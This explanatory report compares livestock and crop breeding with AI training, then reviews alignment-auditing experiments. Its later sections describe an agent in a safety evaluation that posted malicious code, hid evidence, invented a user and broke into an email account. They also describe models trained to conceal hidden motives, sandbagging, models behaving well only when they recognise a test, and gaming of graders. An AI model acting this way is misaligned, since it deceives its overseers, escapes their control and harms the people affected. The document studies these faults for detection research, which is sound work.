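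Two research groups then found that a single region of the genome accounts for most of the difference. *The nedd-8 activating enzyme gene underlies genetic resistance to infectious pancreatic necrosis* attributes 80% to 100% of the genetic variance in deaths to this region. With markers for the region, breeders could choose resistant fish that had never been exposed to the virus. Reported outbreaks in Norway fell from 223 in 2009 to 19 in 2019, according to *Identification of a New Infectious Pancreatic Necrosis Virus (IPNV) Variant*.

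Breeding was not the only change in those years. The Norwegian Veterinary Institute's *Infectious Pancreatic Necrosis (IPN)* also credits efforts to clear persistent strains of the virus from hatcheries, and notes that many farmed salmon are vaccinated. Nobody has separated these contributions, but because the region has such a large effect, breeding probably deserves a good part of the credit.

The breeders relied only on the gene's location. Researchers first suspected *cdh1*, a gene in the region, but later work pointed to the gene for the nedd-8 activating enzyme. The markers predicted resistance equally well whichever gene was responsible. But a programme that depends on one gene is vulnerable if the virus changes. Norwegian researchers have since isolated a new variant of the virus from an outbreak that killed salmon with one or even two copies of the resistant version of the gene.

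### Rice that survives floods

Swarna, a popular rice variety in India, usually dies if a flood covers it for more than ten days. FR13A, another rice, survives because of the gene *Sub1A*. The 2026 review *Waterlogging and hypoxia in plant abiotic stress* explains that many rice plants respond to flooding by growing taller, which burns the sugars and starch they need to recover. *Sub1A* suppresses this growth, so the plant saves its reserves and uses them to regrow once the flood recedes.

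Breeders moved the gene into Swarna by marker-assisted backcrossing. They crossed Swarna with FR13A and then crossed the offspring back to Swarna over several generations. In each generation, they used markers to pick plants with the *Sub1* region and as little other FR13A DNA as possible. The finished varieties keep more than 95% of the popular parent's genome. Without markers, the breeders would have had to flood every generation to see which plants survived, and they could only have guessed how much unwanted DNA remained.

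In trials across four Asian countries, the *Sub1* varieties yielded 1.0 to 2.5 tonnes per hectare more than the originals after 14 to 18 days under water. *No yield penalty under favorable conditions paving the way for successful adoption* finds that the *Sub1* varieties yield no less than the originals in years without a flood. This matters to farmers because their fields usually flood only once every two to five years.

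Estimates of the wider effect are rougher. The review *Helping feed the world with rice innovations* cites a study of 4,744 farming households in eastern India that compared farmers who grew the new variety with similar farmers who did not. From this comparison, researchers calculated that the variety added 6.25 million tonnes of rice across three states, but the two groups may have differed in ways the survey missed.

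### Editing a gene that breeders could not select

In all the cases so far, the useful version of the gene already existed in some animal or plant, and breeders only had to find it and spread it. But almost no pig is born with the protective change found in CD163 pigs, which were edited to resist porcine reproductive and respiratory syndrome (PRRS), so breeders cannot use markers to select for it. This is the only case here where the remedy itself required knowledge of the mechanism, namely how the virus enters the animal.

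Johnsson cites simulations suggesting that edited pigs, combined with partly protective vaccines, could eliminate the disease. When that review appeared in 2023, the edited pigs were still experimental and not yet used on farms.

Researchers can also edit the hornless variant into dairy breeds, which would spare calves the painful removal of their horns. For this trait, unlike PRRS resistance of this kind, breeders have an alternative to editing. Hornless animals already exist in many breeds, and breeders can select them with the DNA chips they use for genomic selection. Simulations suggest that editing would sacrifice less genetic gain and cause less inbreeding than selecting for the existing variant.

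Editing is much less promising for traits such as growth or milk yield. A marker can be useful if it lies near the causal variant, but an edit has to change the causal variant itself, and confirming a single one takes years. Many edits would also have to succeed in the same embryo. Even if each had an optimistic 20% chance, five edits would all succeed in only about one embryo in 3,000. Most genes also affect several traits, so an edit that improves one trait may harm another.

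### The search for genes behind yield

Many geneticists expected the approach that worked for defects to work for all other traits. In 2000 the geneticist Grahame Bulfield proposed a four-phase plan: build maps of genetic markers, use them to find the regions that affect valuable traits, identify the genes in those regions, and work out how each gene produces its effect. Johnsson quotes Bulfield's hope that this would give breeders control over "currently intractable traits" such as fertility and disease resistance.

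The maps of that time had only about 150 markers for the whole cattle genome, so a region could hold more than a hundred genes. The review *Toward Genome-Based Selection in Asian Seabass* gives this coarseness as the reason marker-assisted selection achieved less than people expected. Markers so far from a gene soon stop tracking it, so the breeder selects the wrong animals.

Better maps did not make marker-assisted selection work for most valuable traits, because these traits depend on thousands of genetic variants with small effects. Some of the variants are also too rare for researchers to estimate their effects well, and others act differently depending on which versions of other genes are present. Johnsson describes marker-assisted selection for these traits as "essentially dead" by 2015. Breeding programmes still use it routinely to test for defects caused by variants with large effects.

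The money spent on the search for causes was not all wasted, because it paid for the reference genomes and much of the technology behind the DNA chips that breeders then used for genomic selection. The search did eventually speed up breeding, though not in the way Bulfield had planned.

### Claims that one gene raises yield

Plant biologists have kept looking for single genes that raise yield. Khaipho-Burch, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Scale up trials to validate modified crops' benefits*, examined two decades of claims that such genes increase yield by 10% to 68%. They report that nobody has confirmed any of these claims in farm-like conditions. Breeders regard an increase of 1% to 5% in one generation as a true breakthrough.

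The best evidence on how often a single gene raises yield comes from the seed company Corteva, which spent about two decades testing 1,671 genes from 47 species in maize. In the first trials, 22 raised yield enough to justify further work, and one, *zmm28*, performed as well as the company had hoped. It raised yield by around 2% in trials of 48 hybrids over four years, across 58 combinations of place and season.

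Several of the larger claims probably come from poor measurement. Some researchers grew plants in greenhouses or tiny plots, reported only their best plots, or compared the modified plants with old varieties that yield a fraction as much as modern ones. Others weighed single plants. A taller plant may yield more by taking light from its neighbours, but a field of such plants would gain nothing.

Khaipho-Burch and colleagues also argue that successes are likely to be few because breeders have selected crops for yield for so long that any version of a gene that helps in most places is probably already in commercial varieties. The major exceptions are the dwarfing genes of the Green Revolution, which made wheat and rice shorter and less prone to wind damage, and raised yields in combination with synthetic fertiliser.

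Their argument applies to yield without disease or other stresses, so it does not conflict with the salmon and rice cases. Breeders who select for yield in ordinary years put little selection pressure on genes that matter only in a flood.

### Harm from selecting on one target

Breeders who select hard on one trait also change others, often for the worse, as with the pig stress deaths. Meat chickens bred for fast growth became prone to leg disorders and heart failure. Breeders can see both problems in the birds, so they can record them and select against them without DNA data.

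In dairy cattle, fertility fell as milk yield rose. *Detection of haplotypes associated with prenatal death in dairy cattle* (2013) states that selection for milk explains only half of the decline. The researchers suspected that lethal recessive defects might account for some of the rest, and they found such defects when they searched the DNA profiles of three French breeds, including 47,878 Holsteins. But a defect that kills one embryo in 1,600 cannot explain much of a decline across a whole breed, and it would take a great many such defects to account for the rest.

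The main remedy was to measure more traits. Farmers could see the problem in their insemination records. US breeders began to select on fertility once it had its own breeding value, and genomic predictions later helped them do so. Wiggans and Carrillo list six diseases, including mastitis and milk fever, that gained evaluations in 2018, and heifer survival followed in 2020. None of this required knowing how a high milk yield lowers fertility.

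### Muir's hens

Laying hens in shared cages sometimes peck each other to death. Egg producers have usually trimmed the birds' beaks to limit this. *The genetic architecture of socially-affected traits* cites death rates of 22% to 37% among crossbred hens with intact beaks, compared with 2% to 3% among trimmed hens of the same crosses.

Ordinary selection against these deaths has mostly failed. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* gives three reasons. The heritability of mortality is only 3% to 10%. Many hens are still alive when the test ends, so breeders never learn how long they would have lived. The third, more basic reason is that a hen's survival depends partly on the genes of the hens around her.

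Suppose that a hen in a cage of nine lays ten extra eggs because she bullies the others, and that this costs each of her eight cage-mates three eggs. Her own record is ten eggs better, and a breeder who selects the best individual layers will choose her. But the cage as a whole has lost 14 eggs. In general, for a cage of n hens,

cage average = average effect of a hen on herself + (n − 1) × average effect of a hen on each cage-mate

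Selection on individual records mainly improves the effect of an animal's genes on its own performance. If bullies perform well, such selection worsens the effect of those genes on each cage mate's performance, which counts eight times in a cage of nine because each animal has eight cage mates.

The standard methods of the time did not account for animals' effects on one another. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* recounts that Lush calculated how much weight a breeder should give to a family's average and to the individual's own record. The answer depended only on heritability, because the calculation assumed there were no such effects. Later theorists added a term for them.

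Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, applied the idea to White Leghorns. Each cage held the offspring of one cock, and Muir kept or rejected the whole family according to how the cage performed. Because the hens in a cage shared many genes, choosing the best cages also selected for genes that made hens better cagemates.

| Measured over a year | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
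|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total egg mass | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. In the sixth, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens housed alone (9.1%), which suggests that trimming the selected hens' beaks would have saved few if any lives.

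Muir kept the unselected hens in single cages, so he had no unselected hens in shared cages to show how much conditions had improved between the second generation and the sixth. Still, a fall from 68% to 8.8% is a lot to attribute to better care. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* describes experiments on population size in flour beetles and leaf area in *Arabidopsis*, a small weed, in which selecting groups also worked but selecting individuals did not.

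Muir understood from watching hens and from theory that hens were dying because of their cage-mates, and so knew what to measure. Muir did this without using DNA data or knowing of any gene for aggression.

DNA data have not yet made it easy to breed hens that survive longer. Geneticists estimate that cage-mates' genes account for 33% to 76% of the heritable variation in survival time. But two decades after Muir's experiment, Alemu, Calus and colleagues (2016), in *Genomic prediction of survival time in a population of brown laying hens*, call genetic improvement of survival "challenging".

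### When knowing the cause paid off

The next table compares how people noticed each problem with the knowledge they used to deal with it.

| Problem | How people noticed it | What the remedy relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Stress deaths in pigs | Sudden deaths, poor meat | Causal variant |
| BLAD in cattle | Sick calves | Causal variant |
| Embryo deaths in cattle | Haplotypes that no animal carried twice | Location, through markers |
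| IPN in salmon | Dead fish | Location, through markers |
| Flooded rice | Dead crops | Location, through markers |
| PRRS in pigs | Sick pigs | Mechanism |
| Falling dairy fertility | Insemination records | Better measurement |
| Deaths in caged hens | Dead hens | Better measurement |

In seven of the eight cases, people noticed the problem by observing the animals or plants. Only the embryo deaths were discovered through DNA data, and even then breeders needed conception records to confirm them. Knowledge of genes mostly helped with the next step, working out which animals or plants to breed from.

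It helped when one gene had a large effect, as in all six genetic remedies in the table. A large effect makes the gene easier to find and a test for it worth paying for. No single gene has a large effect on yield or, as far as anyone knows, on survival in hens.

Genetic knowledge also helped when breeders could not easily observe the trait in the animals or plants they wanted to breed from. Carriers of a recessive defect look healthy, a salmon that has been through an infection test cannot be used for breeding, and floods do not come every year. This agrees with the Lande-Thompson formula. Where breeders can measure the problem directly, as Muir could after switching from selecting single hens to selecting whole cages, they may not need genetic knowledge.

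Understanding the mechanism was essential only when the existing variation lacked the useful change, as with CD163. The rice case is similar in that Swarna lacked *Sub1A*, but breeders could transfer the gene from FR13A by crossing.

These conditions come from a biased sample. Geneticists write up cases like BLAD and *Sub1* because they succeeded, and leave out genes that took ten years to find and then made no difference. Most of the cases also had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much other methods would have achieved in the same time. Without the markers, for instance, salmon breeders would still have selected resistant families.

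Few sources report how many searches for genes were attempted, so a breeder deciding whether to look for one has little evidence of how often they succeed. Corteva got one useful gene out of 1,671. The success rate is similarly low in farm animals, where only a handful of causal variants are known out of thousands of associations. The search for lethal haplotypes did far better, with five confirmed out of 11, but the geneticists looked only for defects with the largest possible effect and had picked the 11 strongest candidates from many thousands of haplotypes.

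## How far the breeding comparison applies to training AI

Whether these lessons carry over to AI depends on how closely training a model resembles breeding an animal. AI researchers have argued about that resemblance for years because they wanted to know whether training can give a powerful AI the goals its developers intend. They have paid little attention to whether examining a model's internals would speed up its improvement.

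### Where the comparison comes from

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the older comparison, which likens training to natural selection. Evolution selected humans purely for passing on their genes, yet humans use contraception. By analogy, training that rewards a model for pursuing one goal may instead teach it to pursue another that coincided with the first during training.

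In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, called natural selection a weak analogy for AI training because developers can deliberately shape training. He thought animal breeding was a better analogy, and that it supported a "much more tentative conclusion". If people were bred to be friendly and *corrigible* (willing to accept correction), he expected them to be so across the whole range of present human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the breeding programme carefully, he thought it might break down only far beyond current human abilities.

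An essay on the forum LessWrong develops the point with dogs. People chose dogs' surroundings and which behaviour to breed for, much as developers choose training texts and scoring rules. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. The essay also argues that gradient descent, the standard training method, should work better than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variant to appear, while training adjusts every weight. A dog's genome also contains no concept of what people want from a companion, whereas a language model can represent that concept and explain it when asked.

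In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) points to another difference. Animals learn over billions of steps during their lives, but what they learned is lost when they die, and only a slight shift in the mix of inherited traits reaches the next generation. Pope was criticising the comparison with evolution, but the same is true of breeding. A sheepdog's puppies have to learn to herd from the beginning, while a developer can start each round of training from the weights the last round produced.

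The essay *genes did misalignment first* refers to conditions, worked out by Oly Sourbut, under which natural selection and gradient descent would turn the same inputs into the same outputs. The mathematics does not establish whether evolution or breeding is the better analogy for training AI. Breeding is more useful for studying whether mechanistic understanding speeds up improvement, because breeders kept records from before and after they could read DNA, and evolution offers no such comparison.

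Ruby (2026), in *AI is a technology like wheat and horses*, makes the breeding comparison for general readers. Ruby likens AI to wheat and horses, which people shaped to their needs without building them from parts, rather than to a car, whose every part an engineer can explain given enough time.

### Objections to the comparison

One objection to the comparison is that dog breeders start from a known animal and change it a little at a time, so every result is still recognisably a dog. AI developers start from a network that could turn into many different things, and their tests constrain only the behaviour they think of testing. One critic on LessWrong gives the example of tigers, which are bright orange because deer cannot easily tell orange from green. Selection hid tigers from deer but did nothing about how they look to animals with better colour vision. Similarly, pug breeders got the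 flat face they wanted, but the dogs also developed breathing trouble.

Another writer agreed that many networks could pass the same tests, but replied that training does not pick among them at random. It tends to find simple solutions, and developers can supply billions of examples to narrow the choice, which is how models learned fluent English, a result no one could get by breeding dogs. The critics answered that the simplest solution to the examples might not be the intended one, because nobody knows which examples would guarantee that it is.

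*Training for Alignment* (Gao and Wolitzky, 2026) makes this dispute more exact with an economic model in which a trainer corrects an agent's behaviour in some situations and hopes that the correction carries over to the rest. The agent adopts a new bias that is a compromise between its old preferences and its training, and acts on that bias in untrained situations. Suppose, for example, that an agent overstates everything by 10 points, the trainer can train it in only half of all situations, and the new bias is midway between the old one and the trained error. If the trainer makes the agent exactly right in the trained half, a bias of 5 remains in the other half. Training it to understate by 2 instead reduces the remaining bias to 4, and the sum of the two squared errors falls from 25 to 20.

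The best training overcorrects, but only if the trainer knows what biases the agent can have. If any pattern of bias is possible, Gao and Wolitzky find that the trainer gains nothing by planning for carry-over. With a more pessimistic objective, the best choice can be to undercorrect or not to train at all. A dog breeder has a fair idea of what dispositions a dog can have, but a developer doesn't have a similar idea for a language model. Interpretability is one way to look for it.

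Other critics think evolution remains the better analogy because of what happens after training. Humans evolved in small groups with few options and then gained technology that let them satisfy their desires in ways that no longer spread their genes. An AI that behaves well as a chat assistant might likewise gain the ability to act without human permission. Developers cannot realistically test how it would behave then, because giving it a little more power at a time reveals little about what it would do once it no longer needed permission.

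Breeders face a mild version of this problem. The genomic model for peas predicted yields well in Italy but hardly at all at the wetter site in Algeria. The breeders could check its predictions by planting a plot in Algeria. The objection is serious for AI because a developer may have no equivalent test, and in that case the evaluation provides little evidence about the outcome that matters most.

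### Christiano's later warning

In November 2026 Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he called the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. His reason, as summarised in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), is that training rewards models for high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

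Christiano's example came from a safety evaluation of Claude by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent hid evidence of its actions and invented a user to argue that the request was reasonable. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

This warning is compatible with Christiano's hopeful 2022 passage about breeding, because the passage describes a careful programme under constant supervision and the warning concerns companies moving at full speed. In the 2022 post, Christiano also agrees with Yudkowsky that, above some level of capability, models with very different motives would all score well in training, because scoring well is how they keep their influence. The equivalent in breeding would be an evaluation that gets less accurate as the animals improve, whereas weighing a chicken works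 as well at 4.2 kg as at 0.9 kg.

In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano says he expects better graders and fixes for gamed scores to help for the next few generations of models. But he does not give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, under control.

### The breeder's equation for a developer

The breeder's equation can help identify where mechanistic understanding might speed up training. The mapping in this table is an analogy, not a finding. The model's *true disposition* is how it would behave in all the situations that matter, including untested ones.

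| Term | In breeding | In training a model | What looking inside could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle time (L) | Average age of parents | Time for one round of retraining and testing | Little, if tests take minutes |
| Accuracy (r) | Correlation between score and true breeding value | Correlation between evaluation and true disposition | A lot, if tests are poor |
| Variation (σ_A) | Spread of breeding values | Differences between candidate models, or between replies to one prompt | Some, if steering creates new candidates |
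| Intensity (i) | How strictly breeders choose parents | How strictly developers choose models or replies | Some, if reading the internals is cheaper than testing |

Developers select both among versions of a model and among a model's replies. They sometimes train several versions and release the best, but each version of a large model is expensive, so they can't be very strict. The best of four candidates is on average only about 1 standard deviation above the mean. Replies take much less compute, so a model can write a hundred answers to one prompt, and the best of a hundred is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

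At the level of replies, the resemblance is more than verbal. In a common form of behavioural training, the developer rewards high scores but applies a penalty, of strength β, when the model moves away from its original habits. In the ideal case, the training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If the penalty is strong, any trait of the replies then changes by about

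change in average trait = (σ_score / β) × r × σ_trait

where r is the correlation between the trait and the score among the original replies, and each σ is a standard deviation. This is the breeder's equation for one cycle, with σ_score / β as the selection intensity.

The same formula applies to traits that nobody meant to change. Suppose the selection intensity is 0.5 and, among a model's replies, the score correlates at 0.6 with helpfulness and 0.3 with flattery. Helpfulness then rises by 0.30 standard deviations and flattery by 0.15. In the same way, breeders who selected pigs for leanness also made them more prone to fatal stress.

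The comparison fits some kinds of training better than others. When a model learns by imitating example answers, training adjusts its weights to make those answers more likely, without selecting from a pool of candidates. A developer can therefore introduce behaviour that the model never showed before, which is closer to crossing in a gene from another breed than to selecting within a herd.

### How much an internal signal could add

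The Lande-Thompson formula gives the extra progress from adding a second source of information to performance records. Applying it to AI training means replacing the heritability with the squared correlation between a behavioural test and the model's true disposition. The share of variance that the markers capture becomes the squared correlation between that disposition and an internal signal, such as a probe's reading.

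Suppose the internal signal has a correlation of 0.4 with the true disposition and its errors are independent of the test's errors. If the test has a correlation of 0.6, then h² is 0.36, p is 0.16, and the combined score has an accuracy of 0.655, which raises progress per round by about 9%. If the test has a correlation of only 0.2, the combined accuracy is 0.434 and progress rises by about 117%. The next table also includes results for partly shared errors, with a correlation of 0.3.

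| Test's correlation with the true disposition | Extra progress, independent errors | Extra progress, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 9% | 3% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 117% | 103% |

Even moderately shared errors remove most of the benefit when the test is good, but most of the benefit remains with the poorest test, because the signal alone is twice as accurate as that test.

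The bottom row, however, assumes that the developer has a signal with a correlation of 0.4 with the true disposition, and nobody can observe that disposition to check the correlation. In practice, a developer might train a probe to predict the test's results. Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.2 with the true disposition, and the probe has a correlation of 0.9 with the test but carries no other information about the disposition. The probe's correlation with the true disposition is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.18, and combining the probe with the test is no more accurate than using the test alone.

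Genomic selection also relies on imperfect records, and it works because much of the error in them is random. Good pasture raises a cow's yield but doesn't change her DNA, so its effect averages out over thousands of cows. Errors in AI tests are often systematic. If a grader gives higher scores for a confident tone, it will overrate every model that sounds confident. That tone has causes inside the model that a probe can detect, so training the probe on more data would make it reproduce the grader's error more accurately.

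Random error is easier to reduce by repeating the test. If a test has a correlation of 0.2 only because of random errors, and those errors are independent on each run, running it six times raises the correlation to 0.45, slightly better than adding the internal signal. Repetition does not reduce systematic error. But under the formula, a different behavioural test with a correlation of 0.4 and independent errors would add exactly as much as the internal signal, so the case for interpretability depends on whether internal signals err in different cases from the tests developers already have.

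### Why looking inside may help less than it helped breeders

Dairy breeders gained most from replacing a test that took years, but an AI developer can sample thousands of a model's replies in minutes. If retraining takes five days and testing takes an hour, replacing the test entirely with a reading of the model's internals would shorten the cycle by less than 1%. In this respect developers resemble pig breeders, who gained mainly through better accuracy.

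Some faults, however, take a long time to show in behaviour. A model might give advice that harms people only after months, or make mistakes late in a task that lasts for days. For such faults, a reliable early sign inside the model would be roughly as valuable as a DNA test on a calf is to a dairy breeder.

Training already uses a model's internals to compute the gradient, which shows how to adjust the weights to raise the score, so interpretability can't add much there. But the gradient also follows any mistakes in the score, so a developer still needs another way to discover them.

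Developers also have better outside information than most breeders. They can write a new test in an afternoon and run it on the same model under identical conditions. They can read transcripts from everyday use, as Anthropic's staff did with sycophancy. Muir reduced deaths in hens by changing what he measured, and this kind of remedy is far easier to apply in AI than in poultry breeding.

Breeders benefited from knowing a single gene when it had a large effect. If a disposition such as sycophancy comes from thousands of small influences spread across a network, locating one of them would help little, as with locating one of the many genes that affect yield.

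### Why it may help more

A breeder's DNA chip reads only a small sample of the genome and doesn't measure what the animal's cells are doing. By contrast, a developer can read every weight in a model, and every activation as it runs, without error. But even a complete record of a system is far from an explanation of how it works, as geneticists learned when sequencing whole genomes barely improved their predictions.

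Quick, easy interventions may therefore matter more. Confirming one causal variant in cattle takes years, partly because nearby variants are inherited with it. In a language model, researchers can alter one component, leave everything else the same and rerun the prompt within seconds, on as many identical copies as they like. If the obstacle to marker-assisted selection was a lack of causal knowledge, AI researchers should be able to overcome it much faster. The causes they find would still need to be few enough, or simple enough, to be useful.

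The most important difference is that a model, unlike cattle, may recognise a test and act differently because of it. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models have a serious fault. If all 20 fail the test and the other 80 pass, the correlation between the result and the fault is 1. If 10 of the faulty models recognise the test and behave well during it, the correlation falls to 0.67. If 18 do, it falls to 0.29, and if all 20 do, every model passes and the test gives no information about which ones are faulty. Running the same test again would not help, since the same models would pass again.

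The closest parallel in breeding is with recessive defects such as the pig stress gene. The halothane test missed most carriers, but the DNA test detected them. By analogy, developers should gain most from internal signals when a fault does not show in tested behaviour. But pigs could not learn to pass the DNA test, whereas training a model against a probe may either reduce the fault or only move it to where the probe does not detect it. Repeated selection also made the buckwheat predictions less accurate, though for the simpler reason that the correlations between markers and traits had changed.

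### Predictions that experiments can check

If the comparison with breeding holds, experiments on AI models should show the following.

- Internal tools should add little on faults that a cheap behavioural test already catches, and much more on faults that behaviour hides. A large benefit on easily tested faults would count against the comparison, and so would no benefit on hidden ones.
- When a team picks the best of several existing models or replies, a probe that merely predicts the fault should do about as well as a full causal explanation. The explanation should pay off when none of the candidates has the desired behaviour and the team has to devise a change.
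- Internal tools should work better on faults with one large cause, such as a secret trigger that researchers have planted in a model, than on faults with many small causes. If so, experiments with planted faults will overstate the benefit for faults that arise in ordinary training.
- A probe trained on a test's own verdicts should add less to that test than a probe trained on cases where researchers know the truth from another source.
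- A signal should lose accuracy faster when developers train against it than when they only use it for checking, and refitting it should restore only part of the loss.
- Where a fair comparison gives both teams the same time and budget, a team with internal tools should finish sooner mainly on faults that are slow or expensive to observe in behaviour. On other faults, spending the same money on more and better behavioural tests should do about as well.

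## Experiments on finding hidden faults in AI models

Since 2025, AI researchers have run experiments that bear on several of these predictions. Most are *auditing games*, in which one group trains a fault into a model, such as a secret political loyalty, and investigators who haven't been told the fault try to identify it. The organisers know the right answer, so they can measure how much more often investigators succeed when given an extra tool. This difference is called the tool's *uplift*. Investigators usually have a fixed number of hours or steps, so the games measure how much a tool improves the odds of finding a fault within that limit, not how much sooner anyone would fix it.

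### A hidden motive and the documents behind it

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first auditing game with human teams in 2025. They used a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study. From these it learned that reward models (the programs that score replies during training) share 52 biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and an aversion to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal why. Four teams had to work out the single motive behind its odd habits, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

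The training data contributed greatly to that success. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, write that earlier wins in this game relied crucially on access to it. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the interpretability tools that helped did so by letting the investigator trace an odd habit back to the documents that had caused it.

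People cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and expert auditors are scarce, so Anthropic researchers gave the game to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). A single agent with chat, training-data search and interpretability tools won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the win rate rose to 42%. They found that the search and the interpretability tools were both key to winning. They had developed the agent on this same game, so the rates may overstate how well it would do on a new one.

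The two kinds of tool overlapped more than their descriptions suggest. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the faulty model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have been little more than a complicated way of searching those documents.

### Reading the motive without the documents

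A real fault may have no documents that reveal it, or too few for a search to find. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether an agent could find the motive from the model's activations alone. Their tool, the *natural language autoencoder*, consists of two modified copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a short text, and the other tries to recreate the activations from that text. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, in the hope that this requires an informative description.

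They trained the tool on general text that did not include the invented documents, and gave it to agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that these agents found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing any of the faulty model's training data. Agents without the tool found it in less than 3% of runs, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the tool's descriptions of the model's activations at points along the reply, and found the habit labelled as a known bias of reward models.

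A sparse autoencoder trained on general text did not help. It had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the motive that connected them.

This is the strongest result of 2026 in favour of examining a model's internals. A tool that reads activations raised the agents' success rate at least fourfold on a fault that the model had learned to conceal, the kind of case where internal information should help most, judging by the breeding comparison. But the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs, and the result comes from one model. It also depended on the choice of layer. When the researchers trained the tool on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but never the motive. They had also extended the grading rules to credit evidence from the model's internals, which the older rules had undercounted.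 That seems reasonable, and they checked the new rules against their own judgement of 22 reports, but the score partly reflects a decision about what counts as finding the motive.

The tool did not help agents that could search only the pretraining text, the large body of writing from which a model first learns. This text contained the invented documents, and the agents often found them almost at once by searching for "reward model". Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed that the fault came from a later stage of training and looked there. The tool raised the success rate of these agents.

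### Probes and sparse autoencoders as detectors

Investigators did badly in another game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). *Sandbagging* means hiding an ability during tests, so test scores alone cannot expose it. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three harmless ones with odd habits meant to mislead. A second team of three or four people at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners spent 160 person-hours examining them, using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It judged only one model correctly, missing one that sandbagged and wrongly flagging all three harmless ones. With another 80 hours and permission to retrain the models, it got two right, which is no better than tossing a coin.

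The probes did better than the black-box methods. They correctly signalled deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also reacted to the harmless models' odd behaviour. The team could not easily calibrate or check the probes, so it did not know how much to trust them when they contradicted the transcripts.

The team tried sparse autoencoders only after the game, when it already knew the answers. The autoencoders showed some promise, but Taylor and colleagues found no strong evidence that any of the methods tried afterwards would have changed the result. So the game is not a fair comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders.

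A probe only predicts, and it needs labelled examples of the fault. A sparse autoencoder needs no labelled examples and should aid understanding by producing readable concepts. If these concepts helped greatly with detection, sparse autoencoders should have done well in auditing games, but mostly they have not. For a fault that the developer can already name, the evidence weakly favours the probe, much as statistical prediction worked better for breeders than the search for individual genes. However, a probe for deception can't reveal a secret loyalty that nobody suspected, and most auditing games involve finding that kind of fault.

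The most effective method in the sandbagging game needed no diagnosis. When the team trained a model on a single correct answer from the relevant test, every sandbagging model recovered its full performance. Some harmless models improved too, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Taylor and colleagues warn that artificially trained faults may be easier to remove than ones that arise on their own.

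### AuditBench

One or two models are too few to rank tools. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model defers to users even when they are wrong, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other people normally. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The team also trained all of the models not to admit to their behaviour, half of them more strictly.

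The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, giving the benchmark more than 11,000 investigations in total.

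With the black-box tools, the agent could have the model continue raw text, write the user's next message, or finish a reply whose opening words the agent had chosen. In the batch versions, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returned all the results. Another tool supplied summaries of conversations that Petri, an automated testing program, had already had with the model.

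| Tool added to chat | Runs in which the agent named the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Any of the three black-box tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text continuation, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Chosen opening words, in batches | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens (which shows what word a middle layer would predict next) and an activation oracle (a second model trained to answer questions about the first one's activations). On models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, the rate stayed at about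 34%. On the more strictly trained models, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

By these figures, the white-box tools averaged about 35% over all 56 models, the same as chat alone. Steering towards honesty pulled that average down, and the other four tools averaged between 38% and 39%. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering did best. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model.

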